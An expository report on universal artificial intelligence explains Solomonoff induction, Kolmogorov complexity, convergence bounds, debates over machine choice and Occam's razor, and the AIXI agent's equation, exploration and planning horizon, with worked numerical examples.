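# Universal artificial intelligence: Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the abstractions meant to make general reinforcement learning scale

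## The problem: acting well in an unknown world

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act in a world whose rules it does not know. The theory starts by assuming that the agent has unlimited computing power, so only the evidence it has gathered limits what it can work out. Under that assumption, one can try to define the best possible behaviour exactly, and ask later how closely a real machine could approach it.

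The theory grew out of a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which forecasts the next piece of data by weighing every program that could have produced the data so far. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined this method with the mathematics of planning for reward and called the resulting agent AIXI, and he published a book on it in 2005. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. General reinforcement learning is the branch in which the next event may depend on everything that has happened before. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites Tor Lattimore's 2014 work for it. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents the theory and two decades of later results to undergraduates. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter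 co-wrote, treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Unlimited computation would not by itself let an agent act well in an unknown world. Hutter (2003) observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could search every line of play to the end. It would not do the same for driving a car or surviving in nature, he argued, because nobody had defined those problems well enough to hand them to an algorithm. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gave another reason. Even with a precise definition, the agent has to find out which world it is in, and while it explores, it forgoes rewards it already knows how to get. Some experiments also do damage that the agent can never repair.

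### Actions, percepts and histories

The formal setting is a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent picks an action, such as a limb movement or a move in a game, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive 1 for a win and 0 at every other step. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, since any bounded range can be shifted and scaled to fit.

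The history, written h, is the full record of actions and percepts up to now. An environment is a rule μ that gives the probability μ(e′ | h, a) of the next percept e′ given the history h and the latest action a. A policy is a rule π that maps the history to an action, or to a probability for each action. Neither rule has to be simple or stable. For example, a door may open only for an agent that knocked ten thousand steps ago, and the laws of the world may change over time. The usual restriction is that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, mostly to avoid integrals.

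*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) explicitly states two assumptions behind the agent-environment loop. The first is that agent and environment affect each other only by exchanging actions and percepts, so nothing in the environment can directly change the agent's internal workings. The second is the reward hypothesis, which holds that some reward signal exists whose maximisation produces the behaviour the designer wants. Majeed defends this hypothesis by arguing that a designer who can tell a good outcome from a bad one can simply reward the good one. That argument is reasonable for chess but weaker for a household robot, because a designer who cannot tell a clean room from a clean room with a broken vase under the sofa will reward both equally.

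### Value and the Bellman equation

Comparing policies requires a single number for each stream of future rewards. A plain sum won't work because it can be infinite over an endless future. The long-run average is finite, but it doesn't reflect finite delays, so an agent that idles for a million steps before starting work scores as well as one that worked from the beginning. Majeed objects to the average for this reason and, like most authors, uses discounting. A reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. In his 2003 account, Hutter instead sums rewards up to a fixed horizon, the agent's lifetime.

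The discount factor γ also determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. Kim and Lee define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards can add up to no more than a chosen share of the greatest possible total. For a share of one per cent, it is 44 steps when γ is 0.9 and 459 steps when γ is 0.99.

The value of a policy at history h is the expected discounted sum of rewards from then on, if the agent follows that policy. The optimal value V*(h) is the highest value that any policy can reach from h. The optimal action-value Q*(h, a) is the value of taking action a after h and acting optimally from then on. With finitely many actions and bounded rewards an optimal policy always exists, though several may tie. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, writes the relation between these quantities as a Bellman equation, named after Richard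 Bellman, who founded the method of solving long decision problems one step at a time:

Q*(h, a) = Σₑ′ μ(e′ | h, a) [ r′ + γ V*(hae′) ],  where V*(h) = maxₐ Q*(h, a)

Σ sums over every possible next percept e′, and μ(e′ | h, a) is the probability of that percept. Inside the brackets, r′ is the reward contained in e′, and hae′ is the old history followed by the new action and percept. V*(hae′) is the best value the agent can achieve from this longer history, and γ discounts it because it lies one step further ahead. In the right-hand equation, the best value at h equals the value of the best action there. An agent that knew Q* could therefore choose the action with the largest Q* at every step without looking further ahead.

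Papers differ in how they scale these values. Hutter's 2014 paper, Majeed and Hutter's *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and Majeed's thesis all leave the discounted sum unscaled. Kim and Lee multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which keeps every value between 0 and 1, and *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for these agents, includes a similar normalising factor. This report uses the unscaled sum, so values run from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). The choice never changes which policy is better, but it does change the numerical size of an error bound. When γ is 0.99, a loss of 1 in unscaled value is a loss of 0.01 in scaled value.

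### When the latest observation is not enough

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes far more about the world, namely that it is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In the usual version the agent can see the state, so its latest observation contains everything relevant and remembering earlier ones adds nothing. Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy is close to an MDP, because how the game reached the current position hardly matters.

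A small task shows what the assumption leaves out. A lamp at the start of a corridor glows red or green with equal probability. The agent walks three steps, out of sight of the lamp, and arrives at two doors. If the lamp was red, the left door gives a reward of 1; if it was green, the right door does. The other door gives nothing, and there are no later rewards. The agent sees the same thing at the doors whichever color the lamp was, so a policy that uses only the latest observation opens the rewarded door half the time, while one that uses the history to recall the color can open it every time.

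The Bellman equation shows exactly how much value an agent loses by forgetting the lamp. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the lamp was red. At the doors, Q* is 1 for the left door and 0 for the right, so V* is 1. One step earlier, the best action is to walk on, which gives no immediate reward and leads to a value of 1, so V* is 0.9. Two steps before the doors it is 0.81, and at the lamp it is 0.729. The policy without memory has half that value on average, about 0.36, and training cannot improve it.

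Adding the lamp's colour to the state, alongside the agent's position, makes the corridor an MDP again. But whoever does this has to know beforehand that the lamp matters. A common substitute is to give the agent a fixed window of recent observations. Leike notes that in the Atari video games that became a standard test in the 2010s, the four most recent frames nearly always contain all the player needs. A window of four fails when the corridor is made longer. Leike also gives the example of a supermarket shopper, who has to remember what is missing at home because they can't see it in the shop.

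Every environment is formally an MDP if the entire history is taken as the state, but this helps very little. In an ordinary MDP with a few hundred states, the Bellman equation relates the values of those states to one another, giving a closed system that a computer can solve. An agent that does not know the probabilities can estimate them by counting what happened on earlier visits to each state. When the states are histories, the equation always defines the value of a history in terms of longer ones. No history ever occurs twice, as Hutter stresses in the 2014 paper, so there are no earlier visits to count. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially. With four actions and ten percepts, each step multiplies it by 40, and ten steps multiply it by about 10^16. Theories of abstraction aim to reduce these histories to a small set of states.

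General reinforcement learning drops other common assumptions along with the Markov property. Leike notes that the agent may not see everything relevant, the world may have infinitely many states, and mistakes may be permanent. Permanent mistakes are easy to overlook because an agent that loses a video game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff can't. General reinforcement learning still assumes that the environment is computable, meaning that some program could generate its percepts or their probabilities.

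### Programs as hypotheses

An agent with a fixed lifetime and finite sets of actions and percepts has only finitely many ways to behave. If it knew μ and had unlimited computation, it could evaluate them all and choose the best. Hutter noted in 2003 that this is unremarkable. The interesting case is when μ is unknown, because the theory then needs a list of candidate worlds and a way to weigh them against each other.

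The list of environments comes from a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program: given a description of another machine, it behaves as that machine would. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would qualify. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the machine receives a program for an environment together with the agent's actions, and it prints the percepts that follow. The program for the corridor with the lamp is a few lines long, and those for a chess opponent or a simulated city would be longer. Since a program is a finite string of bits, one can list all programs, shortest first, and every computable environment appears somewhere on the list. Noisy environments can be handled too, because each amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones. The corridor's random lamp, for example, is an even mixture of a program in which it glows red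 and a program in which it glows green.

Weighting programs by length requires keeping the sum of the weights finite. A natural scheme gives a program of l bits the weight 2^(−l), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. But there are 2^l strings of length l, so if every string were a program, the weights at each length would add up to 1 and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Prefix-free programs, a set in which no program is the beginning of another, avoid this problem. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, and by a theorem of coding theory no prefix-free set can exceed that total. Prefix-free programs also need no separators between them. A machine that reads 010110 can split it only into 0, 10 and 110, because it can detect the end of each program as it reads.

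The last ingredient is a Bayesian mixture, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight and predicts the weighted average of their predictions. After each percept, every weight is multiplied by the probability that its hypothesis gave to that percept and divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it. Suppose a certain door gives a reward with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another, and both hypotheses start with weight 1/2. The mixture predicts a reward with probability 0.7. If the door gives a reward, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7, about 0.64, and the next prediction is about 0.76. If it doesn't, that weight drops to about 0.17. A hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero, so an agent that might face any computable world has to give every such world a positive starting weight. Coin-toss weights on prefix-free programs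 do this, and they form the universal prior used by both Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI.

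## Solomonoff induction: predicting with every program

Solomonoff's predictor handles the learning half of the agent's problem, but not the choice of actions. It receives a sequence of symbols that it cannot influence and, before each new symbol, gives a probability for every possible value. The symbols can be bits, since bits can encode any finite alphabet. Weather records and share prices are already sequences of this kind. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) points out that classification can be treated the same way. Pictures and their labels form one long sequence, and the task is to continue it with the label of the latest picture.

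### Random bits on a universal machine

The construction starts from a universal monotone machine, which reads its program bit by bit from one tape, writes its output on another, and can't change what it has written. Reading more of the program can therefore only lengthen the output. Programs need not stop, so a short program that prints 0 forever is a good hypothesis about a sequence.

Now let a fair coin decide every bit on the input tape. The universal prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. It is a sum of the coin-toss weights of programs, where l(p) is the length of program p in bits:

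M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−l(p)),  over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means that the machine must read every bit of p to finish printing x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same coin tosses once for p and again for every longer program that starts with p. Hutter also derives M(x) by counting, as the share of all strings of a given length that make the machine print x, in the limit as that length goes to infinity. For example, 128 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings start with a given three-bit program. If that program makes the machine print x, so do all 128 strings, and the program contributes 128/1,024, or 1/8.

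The shortest program contributes the largest term to the sum, which links M to Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

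The choice of machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. Suppose machine U can run any program written for machine V once it has read an interpreter of c bits. Then the shortest program for x on U is at most c bits longer than the shortest on V, and c is the same for every x. An interpreter that runs U's programs on V gives a similar bound in the other direction. This result is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s.

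### A prediction by hand

The predicted probability that bit b comes after x is M(xb)/M(x). This is the share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with x that belongs to those printing b next. A toy machine with four programs illustrates the calculation.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 16/64 | 0000000000… |
| B | 3 bits | 8/64 | 0101010101… |
| C | 5 bits | 2/64 | 0101101011… |
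| D | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0101111111… |

All four programs print 0 first, so a first bit of 0 rules none of them out. The probability that the second bit is 1 is then the combined weight of B, C and D divided by the weight of all four, which is 11/27, or about 0.41. If the first four bits turn out to be 0101, A is ruled out. The other three have a total weight of 11/64, and dividing each weight by this total gives B a probability of 8/11, C 2/11 and D 1/11. Only B prints 0 next, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 0.73 and 1 about 0.27. If the next bit is 0, only B remains. If it is 1, C and D remain, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. C then prints 0 and D prints 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 2/3.

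On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs are consistent with any finite amount of data. Besides the programs that alternate forever, there are longer ones that alternate for a million steps and then switch to another pattern, so the prediction never becomes certain.

### Probability that goes missing

Suppose there is also a fifth program, E, four bits long, which prints 0101 and then computes forever without printing anything more. Its weight is 4/64. The total for 0101 is now 15/64, but the programs that go on to print a 0 still weigh 8/64 and those that print a 1 still weigh 3/64. The predicted probability is therefore 0.53 for a 0 and 0.20 for a 1, and the remaining 0.27 is the probability that no bit follows. This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, because M(x) can exceed M(x0) + M(x1) instead of always being equal to it.

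Every universal machine loses probability in this way after every string. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, showed that after a string of n bits the lost share is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Their proof takes any program for the string and puts in front of it an instruction to run the program until it has printed n bits, then print nothing more. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits plus the K(n) bits needed to specify n.

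Normalising repairs the totals by dividing each pair of predictions by its sum. In the example this brings back 8/11 and 3/11. In general the normalised prior starts at 1 for the empty string and grows by the rule

M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) · M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

M_norm is never smaller than M, so any lower bound on M also holds for M_norm. The standard reason for normalising, which Neth (2022) gives in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that a bookmaker can offer an agent with incoherent probabilities a series of bets that it accepts and that together guarantee it a loss. The drawback is that an algorithm can approach M(x) steadily from below but can't do the same for M_norm. One can instead keep M and interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds this interpretation hard to reconcile with the claim that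 bits can encode any prediction problem, since they could then encode the end of the sequence as well.

### The same prior as a mixture of noisy sources

The sum over programs already covers noisy sources, because a program can turn the rest of the random tape into tosses of, say, a bent coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The second form of the universal prior mixes such sources directly:

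ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that source ν produces a sequence beginning with x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some algorithm can produce, for each of its values, rising estimates that converge to that value. The algorithm need not indicate how close each estimate is.

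This class seems less natural than the class of computable probability measures, whose mixture Solomonoff had also considered in 1964. But no algorithm can list all the computable measures and nothing else, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will deliver a probability for every string or get stuck. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, included the programs that get stuck as well. An algorithm can list this larger class, and the mixture over it is itself a member.

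Mathematicians knew early on that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved a stronger result. Taken over all universal machines and all admissible weightings, the two constructions give exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value at the empty string. In one direction, every program for a universal machine consists of a code for some machine T followed by T's input, so grouping the sum for M by T gives a mixture in which each T has weight 2 to the power minus the length of its code. In the other direction, they build a universal machine whose codes reproduce any given admissible set of positive weights on the sources.

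### Why the errors have a finite total

Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, which the predictor does not know. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as the term for μ:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)  for every string x

This property is called dominance. M also has it, with the length of μ's code on the chosen machine in place of K(μ), as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates. The two lengths differ by at most a constant, and K(μ) stands for either one from here on.

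Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which he published in 1978, follows from dominance in a few steps. Dividing by M(x) and taking logarithms shows that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities of the next bit, a measure of error that is never negative. The expected errors therefore add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, even over an infinite sequence. For bits, Pinsker's inequality makes relative entropy at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Hence

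Σₜ E[(M(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where E is the expected value when μ generates the data. For a source of 100 bits the total is at most about 35. An error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors, over all time, is below 3,500. Since the total is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

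If the shortest program for a deterministic sequence has 100 bits, the probabilities that M gives to the wrong continuation add up to at most 100 ln 2, about 69. Each step at which the correct bit gets less than half the probability adds more than 0.5 to this sum, so there can be at most 138 such steps.

Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Suppose each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Hutter shows that the square root of the universal predictor's total expected loss is at most √(2 K(μ) ln 2) larger than the square root of the total for a forecaster who knows μ. For a source of 100 bits, this bound is about 11.8. If the informed forecaster's expected loss is 10,000, the universal predictor's is at most about 12,500, or 25 per cent more. If it is a million, the difference is at most 2.4 per cent.

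The prior also solves a problem with simpler Bayesian methods. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the proportion of black ravens as unknown and all proportions as equally likely. After n ravens, all black, his rule gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. But after a thousand black ravens, it gives only about an even chance that the next thousand are all black. The hypothesis that every raven is black always has probability zero, because spreading the prior evenly over a continuous range gives no weight to any single proportion. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), treat this as a case of a wider failure to confirm universal generalisations. Under the universal prior, "all black" is a short program with a positive weight, and each black raven raises its probability.

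### When the errors come

A bound on the total error doesn't determine when the errors occur. For example, a source that prints 0 for 2^30 steps and 1 ever after has a short program, but M will almost certainly be wrong at the switch, after a billion correct predictions. Hutter states that the total bounds give no guarantee for the next observation.

Hutter did derive a weak bound for individual steps. After n ones in a row, the probability M gives to a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This is below 1/n for most n, but it jumps when n has a short description, so M gives a higher probability to the sun not rising after 2^20 sunrises than after a typical number of similar size. Hutter grants that this looks odd, but he replies that some things do happen at simple numbers, such as the software failures people feared on 1 January 2000, and that the jumps are rare enough for the sum of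 these probabilities to stay finite. Observers also seldom know exactly where a sequence began, and averaging over possible starting points smooths the jumps.

The total error bound can also be far too pessimistic. If each symbol in a sequence is an entire picture, and the same picture appears every time, the total bound allows roughly a million errors when the picture's shortest description is a million bits long. But after one picture, the data contain nearly all the information about the source. Hutter quotes another bound, on future errors, that depends on the complexity of μ given the data so far, and this bound falls to a small number after the first picture.

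Convergence with probability one still allows exceptions. On some sequences, the predictions of two versions of M built on different machines never come to agree. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter showed that proofs based on dominance alone cannot settle whether convergence holds on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness for μ.

### The choice of machine

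On a machine that swaps the lengths of programs B and D in the toy example, "print 0101 and then ones" takes 3 bits and plain alternation takes 6. The probability of a 1 after 0101 then rises from 0.27 to 10/11, about 0.91. Neth calls machines of this sort "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for the next one. The first seems simpler only because English has a word for green and none for grue. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter listed this puzzle among the problems he hoped to show Solomonoff's theory could overcome, and he acknowledged that the attempt might reveal a catch.

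Defenders of the theory usually answer with the invariance theorem. Changing the machine adds at most the length c of an interpreter to K(μ), and so about 0.35c to the bound on squared error. An interpreter of 1,000 bits adds about 350. The total stays finite, and Leike accordingly notes that the predictor succeeds in the long run even on terrible machines. (An agent that also acts has less protection, since a bad machine can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct it.)

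This answer works for infinite data, but real data are finite. Sterkenburg points out that if two machines are fixed first, the difference between their complexities, divided by the length of the sequence, approaches zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, machines can be chosen to make the difference as large as one likes. Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He suggests lengthening the sequence by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data. That reduces the disagreement among machines with short interpreters for one another, but someone still has to decide which family of machines is reasonable.

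Attempts to single out a best machine have failed so far. Markus Müller tried to construct a version of M that does not depend on the machine, but concluded that no similar approach could remove the dependence completely, according to *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016). Solomonoff came to accept the choice of machine as a subjective statement of prior knowledge.

Neth adds a dilemma. Since no algorithm can compute M, defenders recommend computable approximations to it. But as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, every computable predictor has a computable sequence that defeats it. Because the predictor is computable, a program can calculate its probability that the next bit is 1, output 0 if that probability is at least one half and 1 otherwise, and repeat. The predictor then gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence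 probability zero. Two approximations can rule out different sequences in this way, and then nothing guarantees that they ever agree. Defenders can therefore appeal to long-run agreement only for the incomputable M, and they lose that guarantee when they turn to approximations. They could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would add an assumption about the world of the kind Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

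### Occam's razor and the charge of circularity

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and Solomonoff's theory seems to prove that it works. M favours continuations with short programs and is reliable on every computable source, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi suggest an argument of this sort in the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity.

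Sterkenburg rejected this argument in a 2016 paper, using the equivalence that Wood and colleagues proved. Because the possible versions of M are exactly the mixtures over lower semicomputable sources, "M favours short programs" describes the same predictors as "M assumes that the source is lower semicomputable". Any Bayesian mixture over a countable class of sources is reliable if the true source belongs to the class. Its total error, in bits of relative entropy, is at most −log₂ of the weight it gave to that source. The argument therefore amounts to the claim that predictors which assume a lower semicomputable source do well when that assumption is true.

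The proof depends very little on simplicity, as we can see by changing the weights. If we move a complicated source to the top of the list with weight 1/2 and scale down all the others, the new mixture still dominates every source on the list, so it still converges. Some universal machine has exactly this mixture as its M, and on that machine the complicated source counts as simple. Sterkenburg concludes in a 2026 survey that dominance explains the predictor's success and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

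Hutter's partial reply is that, among priors a short program can compute, none improves on the bound for the 2^(−K) weights by more than a constant. Any prior over infinitely many sources must also give most of them very small weights, or the total would be infinite, so it has to give some sources more weight than others. This makes the universal weights a good way to hedge across all computable sources, but it does not show that the world is more likely to follow a source that a given machine can describe briefly. A justification of Occam's razor would need to show that, so Sterkenburg's objection stands.

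### Sources that no program can generate

The convergence theorem assumes a computable source. Hutter defends this assumption by arguing that a physical system no program could simulate would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the view that Turing machines can carry out every possible computation. Sterkenburg answers that computability describes what people can calculate, which gives little reason to expect nature to obey the same limit.

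M can still predict well when the source is not computable. Consider a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. The source is not on the list, but Laplace's rule is, because it is a simple computable predictor, so M dominates it. Laplace's total relative entropy on such a coin grows roughly as half the natural logarithm of the number of tosses, reaching about 7 after a million, and M adds at most a constant. The total is no longer finite, but the average error per toss still goes to zero. Leike notes that M does not merge strongly with every such coin, which means that its predictions about the entire infinite future need not converge to the truth, but he does not count this as a failure of the prior.

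Another guarantee makes no assumption about the source of the sequence. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor p by at most −log₂ of the weight of p, or K(p) bits under the universal weights. The mixture therefore predicts a sequence well if any program does. In 2016 Sterkenburg thought this was the most promising way to defend the theory, since it needs only the claim that every prediction method people can use is computable.

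He is more sceptical in his 2026 survey. By Putnam's argument, a predictor that matches every computable predictor cannot be computable, so it is not a method people can use. Moving to Levin's larger class does not solve the problem. M belongs to that class and dominates it, but predictions are ratios of the form M(xb)/M(x), and an algorithm that can approach M from below cannot in general do the same for the ratios. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, and he doubts that M is much use even as an ideal to approximate. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which that predictor counts as an approximation to M, so the advice to approximate M rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses the machine.

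## AIXI: choosing actions with the universal mixture

Solomonoff's predictor does not affect the sequence it observes, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. The agent's hypotheses therefore have to cover the results of every action it could take. In AIXI, each hypothesis is a program that acts as the environment. Hutter describes the agent and this program as two machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the program reads them and writes percepts on the other. The program must write each percept before it reads the next action, so no percept can depend on a later action.

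The universal prior changes very little. The probability that the environment answers the actions a₁…aₙ with the percepts e₁…eₙ is the coin-toss weight of the programs that do so:

M(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ_q 2^(−l(q)),  over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₙ) = e₁…eₙ

Here U(q, a₁…aₙ) is what the universal machine U prints when it runs program q on those actions. The dominance argument for Solomonoff's predictor still works, and Hutter calls the actions "spectators" in the proof. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities along the history the agent actually produces, but the argument doesn't guarantee convergence for actions the agent doesn't take.

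### Actions are inputs, not evidence

In M(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ), the actions after the bar are inputs to the program. *AIXIjs* warns against reading the bar as ordinary conditional probability, because the theory has no joint distribution over actions and percepts.

The difference matters in the corridor with the lamp. Suppose an agent has records of a hundred walkers who all saw the lamp and chose correctly, so the left door gave a reward every time someone opened it. Now the agent walks the corridor blindfolded and opens the left door. If it treats its own choice as evidence, it infers that the lamp was red and that the reward is certain. It would be just as certain had it opened the other door, even though each door gives a reward half the time.

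*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this mistake, which it calls self-delusion. A hidden variable, here the lamp, influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes, but it does not influence the blindfolded agent's choice. The agent can avoid the mistake by treating its own actions as interventions from outside the model and only its percepts as evidence. It then learns from the effects of an action but not from having chosen it. AIXI follows this rule by construction, because every program receives the actions as input and gains no weight by predicting them. In 2003 Hutter left open an alternative in which the actions are random variables too, and a later agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own actions.

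### The AIXI equation

At step t of a lifetime of m steps, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−l(q))

where the last sum runs over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ, and "arg max" means the action for which everything to its right is largest.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. A complete possible life consists of the actual history so far and some continuation up to step m. For each such life, the sum over q is the total weight of the programs that print exactly its percepts when they receive its actions. A program that got any past percept wrong contributes nothing. All of AIXI's learning happens in this sum, without a separate learning rule. The formula multiplies the weight by the square bracket, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in that life.

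Summing over the possible last percepts eₘ then gives the expected reward for each last action aₘ, and the maximum over aₘ selects the highest. These two operations repeat for step m − 1, then m − 2, and so on back to the present. Strictly, each expectation should be divided by the weight of the programs that fit the history so far. Hutter omits this divisor because it is the same for every action and can't change which one is best.

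Maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. The resulting tree of possibilities, called an expectimax tree, grows exponentially with the number of steps, so practical programs only sample it, a technique called Monte Carlo planning. Looking one step ahead would take much less computation, and it is enough for pure prediction, where a guess has no effect on later data. But Hutter points out that a chess agent that maximises only its next reward plays very badly, even if its reward after every move is based on a count of the pieces on the board.

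The second form of the equation replaces the sum over programs with a Bayesian mixture over environments:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The environments ν are the interactive counterparts of the sources in Solomonoff's mixture. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) gives both forms of the mixture, M and ξ, and describes them as equivalent. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make explicit that the two agree only up to a constant factor, as in pure prediction. Two agents built on the same machine could therefore choose differently if one used M and the other ξ.

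In the mixture form, a policy's value under ξ is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the current posterior. AIXI picks the policy with the highest average. It can't do better than the weighted average of the best values in each environment, since reaching that would require knowing from the start which environment it was in.

### Why AIXI explores

Suppose two environments remain possible given the history, with posterior weights 0.8 and 0.2. Action L gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Action R always gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so trying it once reveals which environment is real.

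An agent that always takes L collects 0.5m over m steps. An agent that tries R first expects 0.2 from that step. With probability 0.8 it then learns that R is worthless and collects 0.5 on each remaining step, and with probability 0.2 it learns that R is better and collects 1. Each remaining step averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the expected total is 0.2 + 0.6(m − 1) = 0.6m − 0.4.

| Steps left (m) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
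|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| R first, then the better action | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 59.6 |
| Best action known from the start | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |

The first two rows tie at four steps, so AIXI explores only when m exceeds 4. The gap between the last two rows is always 0.4, the expected loss from the test (0.5 with probability 0.8). Putting the test off doesn't help, because each step of delay loses another 0.1.

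Many reinforcement learning programs explore by taking a random action now and then. AIXI has no such rule and no bonus for curiosity. Its exploration comes entirely from the maxima that follow each percept in the equation. Suppose the agent had to fix all its actions in advance. Each R would be worth 0.2 on average and each L 0.5, so the best list would be all L however long the agent lived. Trying R is worthwhile only because the agent can choose its later actions based on what it finds.

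If the second environment has weight w, the same calculation shows that the test is worthwhile when m is greater than 1/w − 1. At a weight of 0.01 the agent needs more than 99 remaining steps, and at 2^(−20) it needs more than about a million. An agent with a limited horizon may therefore rationally ignore a promising possibility permanently. Whether AIXI explores enough to end up acting well is a separate question.

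### How far ahead to look

Discounting has a similar effect to a short life. If the agent lives forever with discount factor γ, always taking L is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and trying R first is worth 0.2 + 0.6γ/(1 − γ), so the test is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.75. Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, though the choice of universal machine is arguably another.

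An agent that cares equally about all future steps avoids the choice but may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of a button that gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it, equal to 1 − 1/t at step t. An agent with a known lifetime should press it at the last step. An immortal agent that does not discount has no best policy, because waiting one more step always gives slightly more reward. An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead never presses the button, because it always intends to press at the end of its planning window, which moves forward with every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.540 at step 3, 0.547 at step 4 and 0.525 at step 5, so the agent plans to press at step 4 and has no reason to change that plan before then.

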